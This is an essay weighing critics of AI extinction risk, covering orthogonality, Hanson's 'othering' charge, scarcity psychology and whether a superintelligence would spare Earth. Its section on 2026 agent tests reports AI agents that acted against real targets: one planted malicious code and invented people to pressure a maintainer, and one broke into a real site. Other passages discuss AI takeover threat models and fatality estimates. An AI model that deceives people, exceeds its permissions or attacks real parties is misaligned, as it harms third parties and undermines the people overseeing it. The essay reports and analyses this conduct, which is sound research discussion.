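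Correcting mistakes after they happen has worked well for most technologies, which is the strongest part of LeCun's case. But it works only if people survive the early mistakes and can still correct the system, and Bengio worried that more powerful systems would leave less time to react. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem and that Russell would not. Someone could agree with LeCun about nearly everything and still want a large research programme, because the remaining 0.1% could mean everyone's death.

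Russell's remedy is also a change in design. He wants engineers to stop building machines with fixed objectives and build ones that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would avoid interfering with things if it was uncertain how much people valued them.

Alex Turner, who has studied mathematically when seeking power is the best strategy, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the debaters should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be optimal, or how likely a system is to learn to do it. These probabilities can differ because, as LeCun pointed out, engineers train a system on an objective beforehand, and it then carries out tasks without using that objective. The system may never have learned a strategy that would have scored higher, or it may have learned a behavior that no longer scores well.

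### Can a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

Instrumental convergence is only worrying if a very intelligent machine could have a goal that is bad for us. The orthogonality thesis holds that it could. For example, reversing the sign of a strong chess program's score would make it try to be checkmated, but it would search just as deeply and be just as good at finding moves that serve its goal.

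Pinker and the other critics accept most of this. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker writes, and Zador and LeCun hold that intelligence provides the means to reach a goal, not the goal itself. They use this point to argue that a highly intelligent machine needn't want to conquer us, but it also implies that such a machine needn't care about us.

Pinker rejects this second use. He calls the paperclip scenario "self-refuting" because it requires an AI clever enough to transmute elements but too stupid to understand a simple request. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals. He was right about working out what a speaker means, since modern chatbots interpret "Grab the waiter" as a request to get the waiter's attention.

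But a machine can understand what we want without wanting it too, as a con artist can. Alexander gives the example of Facebook, where everyone knows that people value their offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Pinker's other objection, that nobody would give a machine control of the universe without testing it first, is better, though how much it reassures us depends on how good the tests are.

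Goertzel makes a different argument against orthogonality. He grants that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have an arbitrarily stupid value system, but says that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He gives the example of mammals, which are more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, and of humans, who extend their compassion further than most other mammals do. He thinks an intelligence able to improve itself would tend towards complexity and nuance rather than obsession with a single goal.

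Parental care offers another explanation for the pattern among animals. Mammals feed and protect their young, so natural selection favoured warmth in them, much as Pinker says it favoured dominance in men. Octopuses are also intelligent, but they sometimes eat each other. Humans do care about other species, but we also kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, which is a discouraging precedent for how a more intelligent AI might treat us.

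Goertzel's other evidence is that developers can influence how language models behave by training them. This is good news, but if anything it supports orthogonality. The models that Tice and colleagues trained behaved differently because they were trained on different text, not because some were more intelligent than others.

His argument is stronger when he says that nobody will pick a mind at random from all possible minds. Developers start from human writing and try to make something useful to people, which ought to make terrible goals less likely. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. Anyone who thinks such a machine is likely needs a further argument about how training works and how it fails.

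### Strangers or descendants?

Robin Hanson thinks that people worried about extinction from AI fear it mainly because it is strange. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he accuses them of "othering" AI systems by singling them out for suspicion and control, as people have often done to foreigners. He attributes this partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to fear of change. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), he adds that evolution gave us a deep fear of powerful strangers who might compete with us. He thinks this fear is misplaced with AI systems because they will carry on our culture, including our laws, music and friendships, which makes them "literally our descendants".

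Hanson calls his psychological explanation a guess, based on how much talk about AI has changed since recent advances made human-level AI seem real. But those advances would alarm attentive people even if his explanation were wrong. And describing AI as a relative will probably do little to reassure parents who are told it may kill their children.

He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's instincts. He asks why working adults don't kill all the retired people and take their savings. Most economists, he says, would answer that the law deters them, and that anyone who starts such a grab has to fear being the next target. AI systems made by many competing organisations would face similar pressures. Their makers would test them constantly, partly because the makers would pay for most of the damage.

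*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Hanson, 2023) adds that our human descendants were never going to share our values either. Cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy. Hanson expects the pace to increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so, which would fit a hundred years of change into less than two years. He thinks that if we wouldn't enslave our great-grandchildren to stop them from disagreeing with us, we have no good reason to insist on complete control of AI.

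The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the charge seriously in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024) and reconstructs it as an argument. People concerned about extinction fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, or to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, which would make the extra fear mere favouritism. But if either belief is true, there is good reason for the fear. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who differs from you in that he likes murder, and argues that keeping him away from power isn't bigotry. He also notes that Yudkowsky and people like him don't mind that AI minds run on silicon, and are generally willing to care about the welfare of any that can feel.

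Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power. Hanson compares humans to retired people, but he doesn't mention that workers have a reason to protect retirees because they expect to retire themselves, while no AI expects to become human.

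Still, Carlsmith thinks Hanson has raised an uncomfortable problem. If human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants built a world that we would find worthless however long we thought about it, then anyone who wants to control the values of AI for the sake of the future seems to have the same reason to control the values of those descendants. Carlsmith dislikes this conclusion. One reply is that values change for good reasons. If somebody explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might be glad that he hadn't been able to bind us to his opinion. But Hanson denies that reason had much to do with the change. On his view, Aristotle would still be horrified, and Carlsmith asks why we should then welcome a future that would horrify us.

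A commenter on the essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of the charge. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, the commenter argued, but they don't, because they don't think of themselves as a group with common interests. AIs may not do so either, in which case many takeover stories are wrong to treat them as one agent. Another commenter answered that if none of the AIs reliably cares about people, the result for us could be much the same whether or not they act together.

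### What agents did in 2026

Pinker noted in his essay that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". None has taken over a lab since, but some have acted outside the roles people gave them.

In late July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven AI models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Shivam (2026) reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code.

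The testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards and given the agents internet access on purpose. UK AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026), the institute thought the deception was a by-product of persistence, and that badly configured prompts had made the task harder in some runs.

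OpenAI disclosed another incident of its own, from a test run with the security firm Irregular. A configuration error gave its models internet access after they had been told they had none, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model mistook the site for part of the simulation.

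These agents were trying to finish an exercise, and there is no sign that they wanted to survive or to rule anyone. Pinker and Harnad can fairly cite this, and so can Russell, who argued that a machine could cause trouble without wanting either. An engineer told IT Brief UK that the agent in the British test "did not turn evil", and also attributed its behaviour to goal-seeking.

The agents may instead have been imitating the human hackers in their training text, much as Anthropic's blackmailing model may have been imitating fictional AIs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some cases the agent went straight to the harmful method even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended. This is some evidence of imitation, because an agent that was only looking for the easiest route to its goal would have had little reason to do that.

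The agent may also have believed it was in a fictional scenario. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that the institute wasn't sure at first how far it believed this. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes an experiment on this question that the institute published in October. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 attacked just as often. When the researchers asked whether attacking would be harmful, it often agreed, so it could recognise the harm without being deterred by it.

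The model's reasoning often mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. The institute called this motivated reasoning. An agent that was merely confused should sometimes make the opposite mistake, so the result counts against simple confusion. It doesn't rule out imitation of people, who often reason this way.

If imitation is a large part of the explanation, the projection critique needs revising. Zador and LeCun argued that AI systems would lack our drives because they never went through natural selection. Language models didn't go through it either, but they learned from the writing of people whose ancestors did. Hanson relies on this when he expects AI to inherit friendship and law, but AI could also inherit ambition and skill at making excuses.

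Some of the agents also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. This is a little evidence about coalitions, but the agents had the same task, so it doesn't show that AIs would side with one another against people.

Some models misbehave much more often than others. When Anthropic replayed the attack on the software project from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, against 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). If having a goal were enough to produce this behaviour, the four models should have behaved much more alike. LeCun could say that the other three had better safeguards, and Russell could say that a leading company had built a very capable model without good enough ones.

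Models can also behave well when they could do harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage.

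## Is it scarcity thinking?

Diamandis, who put up the prize for hopeful films, blames the human brain as well as Hollywood for fear of AI. He says the brain is optimised by default around fear and scarcity, and his first example of negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, is predictions of AI doom. In *5 Mindsets for the Decade Ahead* (Diamandis, 2026), he says our brains evolved in a world of scarcity and so default to "threat detection, loss aversion, and zero-sum thinking". His remedy is an "abundance mindset", which means following the falling costs of solar power, gene sequencing and computing, and paying less attention to the headlines.

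Few other critics seem to attribute the concern to scarcity thinking. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* mostly blames alarming news coverage and scare tactics, even though it comes from a group with "abundance" in its name. An essay from the Social Science Research Council calls the warnings an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", and Ng's letter in The Batch blames incentives. A more common, related claim is that a superintelligence would have no reason to fight us because the universe has plenty of energy and materials for everyone.

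"Scarcity thinking" can mean a state of mind that comes from having too little, or a belief that people and AI systems will have to compete for limited resources. A person can have one without the other, as when a relaxed millionaire holds that belief. Psychologists have studied the state of mind, but whether the belief is true depends on what powerful machines would do.

### What shortage does to the mind

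The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir began working in 2008 on the book that popularized the psychology of scarcity, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Science of Scarcity*. They define scarcity as "having less than you feel you need", so a rich person who is short of time can experience it too.

Their theory has two main parts, summarised in *Consequences of scarcity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023). First, people who are short of something concentrate on managing it and neglect other things, which is called tunnelling. Someone short of money may be careful with every dollar and still overlook the interest rate on a loan. Second, worrying about the shortage uses up mental bandwidth, leaving less for reasoning and self-control.

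This theory doesn't fit Diamandis's explanation well. According to the theory, people who feel scarcity focus on pressing needs and neglect the future. For most of the past 25 years, superintelligence was a remote possibility, so people with a scarcity mindset should have been among the last to worry about it. A critic could answer that anyone who expects the world to end by 2030 is short of time and may well focus narrowly on AI. But then the belief would have caused the feeling of scarcity, rather than the reverse.

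The evidence for the theory is also weaker than it once looked. *Replicating scarcity* (Collins, 2022) describes a famous study at a New Jersey shopping mall. Researchers asked shoppers to imagine that their car needed a repair, which cost $300 for some and $3,000 for others, with insurance paying half. The shoppers then did puzzles from an intelligence test. Richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well after imagining the cheap repair, but after the expensive one, the poorer shoppers did much worse, by the equivalent of 13 or 14 IQ points. Collins had long thought this effect was too large to be real.

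In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate 20 scarcity studies, including a version of the mall study. According to The Last Word on Nothing's *An Empirical Audit*, the work came out of a course for PhD students, who chose the topic. The team started with 198 articles that cited an influential 2012 paper by Mullainathan, Shafir and Anuj Shah, and selected 20 studies they could run online. They used 2.5 times as many participants as the original studies and registered their methods in advance.

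Only four of the 20 replications produced statistically significant results, and the mall study wasn't one of them. The effect was smaller than the original in 80% of the studies and went in the opposite direction in 30%. In three of the four successes, people were made to feel short of money and then asked to make a financial decision. O'Donnell and colleagues concluded that feeling poor may affect financial decisions, but that reminders of scarcity had little influence on thinking ability or well-being in these studies.

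Shah, Zhao and colleagues (2023) defended the original research in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit*. Their group, which included Mullainathan and Shafir, had already pointed out errors in a 2022 draft. For example, the replicators had excluded people who clicked zero times in one task and had counted two people twice in another. The replicators accepted these points and redid the analyses in *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022), but the results hardly changed. One correlation rose from 0.027 to 0.033, and the other stayed at 0.09.

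Other problems mattered more. The replicators withdrew one replication because their materials differed from the originals, and they acknowledged that two of the 20 original findings had not been significant. Excluding these three leaves four successes among 17 findings, or about 24%.

The audit covered only studies that could run online, and remembering a time when you were broke is different from being broke. Some of the largest effects in this research come from field studies that the students couldn't repeat. Newer experiments also support the theory. In one by Huang and colleagues, students who recalled being short of money lost more time when switching between tasks, but the study had only 68 participants. Haushofer and Salicath (2023) reviewed work on how scarcity and stress affect people's decisions in *The Psychology of Poverty* and judged the evidence "relatively weak".

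### Angry Blueberries

Much of the evidence for tunnelling comes from a video game called Angry Blueberries, which Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir used in their 2012 paper. Players fired blueberries at seven targets on each level, earning a point for every target they hit and three more for clearing the level. The researchers gave "rich" players 150 shots, or 15 per level, and "poor" players 30 shots, or three per level. Some players in each group could borrow extra shots once they had used up those for a level, but each extra shot took two from their total budget.

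The poor players typically spent about 3.2 seconds aiming their first shot on a level, against 2.3 seconds for the rich, and scored more points per shot. The original authors took this as evidence that scarcity makes people focus. But when players could borrow, the poor borrowed about 24% of their budget, against 2% for the rich, and did worse as a result. The authors took this as evidence that scarcity also makes people neglect the drawbacks of a loan.

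*Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, September 2026) showed that the rules of the game could explain both results. The first shot on a level is the most valuable because there are more targets to hit. Players averaged 2.81 points on their first shot and 1.80 on their third, and the rich averaged 0.69 on their fifteenth. The poor had a higher average per shot because they had to stop after three. They also borrowed more because they ran out of shots far more often.

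| | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Points per shot, whole game, no borrowing | 1.67 | 2.31 |
| Points per shot, first three shots only | 2.53 | 2.63 |
| Levels on which players could choose to borrow | 2% | 45% |
| How often they borrowed when they could | 100% | 69% |

The original experiment had only 68 players, too few to show that the two groups shot equally well. But the same researchers repeated it in 2019 with 974 players, and tho Pesch and colleagues found no meaningful difference on the first three shots in that study. The comparison of borrowing is less reliable, because only 40% of the rich players ever had the option to borrow, and those players may have been unusual.

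To avoid this problem, tho Pesch and colleagues ran a new version with 174 people in which both groups faced the same choice equally often. On each of the first ten levels, players could give up shots to insure some of their points against a drought with a 50% chance of happening. Eight of the offers were worth buying and two were scams. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, the poor should have bought less of the good insurance. On average, the poor bought 4.74 of the eight good policies and the rich bought 4.92, and the poor were less likely to buy the scams.

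The new study fell short of its planned 200 participants, changed its planned analysis, and used an artificial game that may have little bearing on real poverty. Despite these weaknesses, it's a serious problem for tunnelling, because Pesch and colleagues know of no other evidence that scarcity creates such a mindset. They also cite a study in which people were more likely to notice something unexpected, such as a gorilla appearing in a video, just before payday, when money was tightest. We wouldn't expect this if scarcity caused tunnelling.

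They also complain that nobody has clearly defined what belongs inside the tunnel. A supporter of the theory can therefore credit focus for anything poor people do well and blame neglect for anything they do badly. A skeptic of AI risk could use the theory just as loosely, by describing any interest in extinction as tunnelling.

No published study seems to have tested whether feeling short of money, time or anything else makes people more likely to expect extinction from AI. Researchers mostly use scarcity theory to study money. *Scarcity mindset's positive association with using alternative financial services* is about where people borrow and cash cheques, and *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* is about how people weigh risks and delays.

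The closest test may be *Four Failures to Demonstrate that Scarcity Magnifies Preference for Familiarity* (Antonoplis and Chen, 2022). In three experiments and a survey, people preferred familiar things to unfamiliar ones, as expected, but scarcity didn't strengthen the preference. This is slight evidence against the idea that scarcity makes people averse to new technology. A more direct test would be to ask the same people about AI just before and just after payday.

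### Do we notice only the bad news?

Negativity bias has much better support than tunnelling. Most people mind losing $100 more than they enjoy winning $100, and alarming news tends to hold attention better than reassuring news. The public quite plausibly hears more about extinction than it would if journalists and readers had no such bias.

But according to Diamandis, everybody's brain works this way, and a bias that everyone shares can't by itself explain why Hinton is worried and LeCun isn't. People also have an optimism bias, which is why many expect to be luckier than average in health and marriage. Nobody has measured how these two biases combine when people estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

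Giving a danger a lot of weight is also different from overestimating its probability. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying is as bad as losing 1,000 units if the rustle is a predator. The animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. There will usually be no predator, but the animal hasn't misjudged the odds. Someone who wants strong precautions against a 5% chance of extinction may be reasoning in the same way. To show that this person is biased, a critic needs an argument about AI that shows 5% is too high.

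Diamandis reasons like this about health. He helped found Fountain Life, a company that screens people for disease, and he says it finds unknown cancers in 3.4% of its patients. In the same essay, he describes telling a group of about forty successful people that one of their members had died of a heart attack at 54. Half of them booked a Fountain Life appointment that day. He praises them for taking control and doesn't suggest that they acted out of negativity bias.

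He also cites a 2019 study in which optimists lived 11 to 15% longer than pessimists. Even if optimism caused the difference, that would be a reason to be cheerful, not evidence that optimists make better forecasts.

### Is there enough sunlight for everyone?

In a zero-sum contest, one side can gain only what the other loses. Diamandis thinks technology lets us escape such contests by making more of everything. He points out that the Earth receives more solar energy in an hour than humanity uses in a year. If resources are so plentiful, a superintelligence might have no reason to take ours.

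People who believed in abundance were right to reject forecasts of shortage, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's predictions of mass famine. People concerned about AI have a different fear, which is that humans won't get a share, however much there is. Similarly, the number of horses fell even though cars made the economy richer.

The Sun is the best example of how little a superintelligence could lose by leaving us alone. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere with a radius (d) of 150 billion metres. The Earth blocks a disc with a radius (r) of 6.4 million metres. We therefore receive πr²/4πd² of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than a billionth of the energy.

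Yudkowsky answered this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), a reply to effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and often say that the solar system is big enough for everyone. He compared the Earth's share of the sunlight to $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he would need a reason to do it, just as a superintelligence would need a reason to leave the Earth its sunlight. He would also run out of money after about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are more things than that he could spend $77 on.

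So it matters whether a superintelligence would want that last billionth. Instrumental convergence implies that more energy helps with nearly any goal, but a machine with modest goals might stop at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect some ambitious systems, but a weaker reason to expect one that would take every watt.

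Abundance also wouldn't remove an AI's motives other than wanting resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival to the first. The first might find it easier to kill us than to watch us forever, and it could have this reason even with more energy than it could ever use. An AI might also kill people by accident. In a comment on the same essay, Christiano says that rapid industrial growth could wreck the Earth's climate, which he considers much more plausible than a Dyson sphere killing us.

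### Would caring slightly be enough?

Several readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* on LessWrong thought Yudkowsky had chosen a bad example, because Arnault does give money away. One reader put his donations at around $100 million. That would be about 0.06% of his fortune, more than a million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Another pointed out that we would be asking to keep something we already have, not asking for a gift. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and that the essay was about machines that don't care about us at all.

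Christiano is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence would be totally indifferent to us. He guesses that killing humanity would gain it somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and we spend far more than that on protecting animals and honouring gods that most of us don't believe in. If an AI cared about us even that much, it would have reason to let us live. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mostly because AIs might fight one another or find killing useful during the takeover.

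*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, attempts a fuller estimate. It assumes that AIs with the wrong goals have taken power. It gives an 85% chance that they have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a slight motive is enough to protect us from their industrial expansion. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that both are true. After some adjustments, it estimates a 15% chance that the expansion kills everyone. Adding 5% for deaths in the takeover and 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people brings the chance of extinction to about 25%. On average, about half of all people would die.

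AIs with only a slight motive to keep people alive might still fail to do so. They might be in too much of a hurry to accept even a month's delay, or each might fear losing a race with the others. They might also never get round to it, just as human organisations rarely attend to their smallest priorities. An AI that did keep people alive might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

Soares objects that getting an AI to care about us even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is nearly as hard as getting it to share our values fully. One reader of the Redwood Research estimate similarly argued that an AI that cared about something related to humans might fill computers with crude simulated people who praised its work all day. This reader put the chance that AIs would care enough to keep us alive at no more than 10 to 15%, compared with 85% in the original estimate.

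Nobody has data that could settle which figure is closer. Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system doesn't protect us by itself, but this doesn't show that a takeover would kill everyone. His argument also requires the machine to be almost perfectly indifferent to us, which Christiano has given reasonable grounds to doubt. A person could accept all of Christiano's reasoning and still be very worried, because survivors of a takeover would have permanently lost control of their future.

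### Could people stay useful?

A machine that didn't care about us might still keep us around if we were useful to it. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and perhaps we could do something for AI that would be inconvenient for it to do itself.

The economic theory of comparative advantage seems to support this hope. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and another 10 to make 15 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both work less, even though Freedonia is better at making both foods. By the same logic, a superintelligence could be better than us at everything and still gain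 by trading with us.

Yudkowsky points out that this calculation assumes the people of Sylvania will go on existing whatever happens. It compares trading with them to leaving them alone, and leaves out the option of taking their land. A superintelligence could prefer to take our land and sunlight if it could produce more with them than we would ever sell it. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but the work many of them could do was worth less than the hay they ate.

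A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that humans might have another kind of value to a superintelligence. It might one day meet other superintelligences, perhaps built by aliens, and want them to trust it. Sparing the species that created it would be an easy way to show that it doesn't betray its partners. Another commenter replied that other superintelligences would probably regard humans as "type of rocks" and wouldn't think worse of a machine for how it treated them. Both commenters are guessing about superintelligences that may not exist, so it's hard to know how much comfort to take from the argument.

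Our usefulness probably protects us better in the near term. Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations and make chips, so a machine that killed everyone now would soon stop working. But Diamandis expects AI to make intelligence nearly free and robots to push the cost of physical labour towards zero. If he is right, there may be abundance for everyone who has a share, but the work we could offer a superintelligence in exchange for our share will be worth almost nothing.

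## Is it displaced fear of death or old trauma?

Unlike Diamandis and most of the other critics, Michael Smith spent years inside the rationalist community. Smith, who posts on LessWrong as Valentine, joined in 2011, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and taught there, then mostly left in late 2018. CFAR ran workshops on clear thinking. Its founders split it off from the Singularity Institute so that the institute's staff could focus on AI safety research. Smith suspects that many people in these circles are frightened of something that has little to do with AI, and says he used to be one of them.

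### The apocalypse as an addiction

Smith first set out the idea in November 2022, in a LessWrong post called "Here's the exit". His worst years among the rationalists were 2015 and 2016, and they ended in a breakdown. He wrote that while he was caught up in it, even how CFAR dealt with rubbish at its workshops seemed to matter to humanity's survival.

Smith compares the experience to alcoholism. An alcoholic drinks to numb an unbearable feeling, but the cause remains, so the feeling returns and he drinks again. Smith thinks rationalists use hard thinking the same way. Someone with an old dread escapes from it into arguments about AI, which are absorbing and seem to justify the dread. But the arguments are also alarming, so they keep the body ready to fight or run, which gives the person more to escape from. Smith's remedy is to notice when thoughts of AI come up, pause, and pay attention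 to one's feet and breathing for a few seconds. Over time, this should make the original fear bearable. He told readers they couldn't do much about the real problem until they had "sobered up" in this way.

The second post, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Smith, 2025), is gentler and describes the mechanism in more detail. It starts with a theory from Smith's father that people who can't face their own death suppress the fear, which then affects how they see the whole world and leads them to turn a plausible worry into the end of everything. Smith now doubts that the fear is all about death and suggests the cause may be pain from infancy.

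Suppose a baby needed comfort and nobody held it, at an age when it had no concept of people, objects or time. It can't remember this as an event, so the distress becomes part of how reality seems. The baby grows into a clever adult, and the part of him that still wants comfort can only "cry" by describing the world as horrifying. He meets other people in the same state, who agree that things are terrible, and for a moment he feels heard. But their agreement doesn't comfort him, so he describes the world as even worse, and so do the others. To an outsider, they look like intelligent people who keep discovering that the situation is worse than they thought.

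Smith says something like this happened to him at a retreat, probably in 2015. He was explaining to a facilitator that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said he didn't follow all of it, but that Smith seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Smith began to cry. He felt better afterwards, though neither of them had learned anything about existential risk.

Smith's best guess is that the community exaggerates a real danger. In 2022 he wrote that the standard arguments for the danger might be perfectly correct, and by 2025 he had ordered a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a reader took him to mean that the danger was all projection, he answered that the chance of this was "nonzero, but close to zero". So he makes the causal and practical claims, but only a weak version of the truth claim.

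### Fear without the belief, and the belief without fear

Some readers of the first post recognised themselves or people they knew in it. One had spiralled badly in 2018 and wished the post had existed then. Another had worried as a teenager about nuclear war and environmental collapse, long before AI seemed worth worrying about, and had decided that the worry came from not wanting to die. A third knew two people whose anxiety had attached itself to the environment, which let them see themselves as caring people concerned for the whole planet when they might have done better to see a doctor. So the process Smith describes, or something close to it, probably happens to some people.

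Others held the belief without the feeling. One reader's inner life was nothing like Smith's description, but they still thought AI would probably wipe out humanity. Another had the opposite worry, that anyone who really believed in the danger ought to be more upset. This reader tried picturing the catastrophe and felt a sort of calm sadness.

The most informative reply came from a reader who said that the description fitted their past well and that the advice would have helped them a lot. They had since calmed down and still thought AI might kill everyone. If dread had been sustaining the belief, we would expect the belief to weaken when the dread did.

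Some very fearful people also report little concern about AI. Under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one commenter reported a lifelong anxiety disorder and not much worry about AI. Another claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on LessWrong, but expected dangerous AI to take much longer to arrive than they did. Smith replied that most trauma doesn't turn people into alcoholics either, because that takes a particular combination of trauma, ways of coping and opportunities. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since nobody has measured any of those things.

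Comments under a blog post can show that every combination of fear and belief exists. They can't show how common each one is.

### Drunk or sober

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with a fair amount of the 2022 post. He thought that decisions driven by deep fear often backfire, and that many rationalists run in an emergency mode that is bad for long-term planning. He had found it useful to pay attention to his body, which had even helped with his annoyance at the post. But he rejected the post's choice between being drunk and being sober. He wrote that people who were still partway through sorting out their emotions probably did almost all the good and important work in history. Another reader added that working on one's traumas can also become a trap, because believing "I must fix myself first" can be as paralysing as believing "everything depends on me".

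Several readers accused Smith of assuming that everyone's mind works like his. One said the post would have been very valuable if it had claimed only that some people feel strongly about AI because of pain that has nothing to do with AI. Smith had written instead that anyone in terror of the end of the world is living in a kind of illusion. He had also written that if your body is in emergency mode, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are misperceiving reality.

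A commenter tested this rule by imagining that you are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take almost 28 hours. No single minute matters much, but you should obviously start now and not stop for long. Someone else pointed out that a pounding heart wouldn't help you turn the dials. Smith's rule works for panic but is wrong about urgency, and much of the argument over his posts comes from treating panic and urgency as the same thing.

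One reader found that the post itself made them feel helpless. It told frightened people to distrust their own thoughts, which this reader said fear already makes them do.

The second post makes fewer claims about other people's minds, and a commenter thanked Smith for listening. The post still drew an accusation of Bulverism.

### Can a good argument tell us whether fear is at work?

Smith asks his readers to compare a world where AI is about to destroy us with one where a frightened community has talked itself into thinking so. He says compelling arguments for doom would circulate in both, so we can't use the quality of the arguments to tell which world we are in.

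One commenter answered that people may be terrified or calm whether or not the danger is real, and that a real danger is equally deadly either way. Evidence of terror would be a reason to trust certain arguments less, but not to conclude that we are safe. Many people in the field put the chance of disaster within ten years at between 5% and 20%. If fear had doubled someone's estimate from 5% to 10%, correcting the mistake would still leave a 5% chance of disaster.

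Smith is also too quick to treat all the arguments alike. A frightened community can easily produce a gripping essay, but fear didn't make AI agents attack real targets in July 2026. It may still affect how people interpret those attacks.

The theory is weakest at explaining why people from outside the rationalist community became concerned. One commenter thought it implausible that childhood trauma had distorted so many accomplished researchers' judgement on this subject but not on subjects where their results could be checked. The commenter added that building a superintelligence with no reliable way to control it is dangerous regardless of what Geoffrey Hinton's childhood was like.

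Smith's readers suggested other reasons that predictions of doom appeal to people. One thought that people who worry about something nobody around them worries about are lonely, and that a shared deadline gives them company. Another, Nate Showell, suggested that the end of the world is a good excuse for ignoring unpaid bills and dirty dishes. Smith was happy to consider these explanations. He isn't attached to the trauma theory, and mainly wants people to accept that predictions of doom spread partly because of their apocalyptic content.

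That much is very likely true, as it is of alarming news in general. But such theories are easy to invent, as Alexander showed with his made-up account of why Einstein believed in black holes. They are more useful when they lead to different predictions that can be checked. If Showell is right, people who keep up with their chores should worry less about AI. If the reader who blamed loneliness is right, people with many friends outside the field should worry less.

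### An appointment in January 2028

Smith wrote *Consider chilling out in 2028* in about June 2025, when the scenario *AI 2027* was new and widely read. He proposed January 2028 as a date for finding out. If the situation then felt "basically like it does today", he said, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, which investors place in advance to sell at a set price so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Talk about AI reminded him of a Shepard tone, a loop of sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. He expected people in 2028 to give excellent new reasons for thinking that doom was a few years away.

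Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that hardly anyone had predicted disaster by then. He said most people he knew who expected powerful AI soon put its arrival between about 2032 and 2037. Habryka estimated that Smith's plan made no sense under about 80% of the predictions people had put on record. Smith said he hadn't known this.

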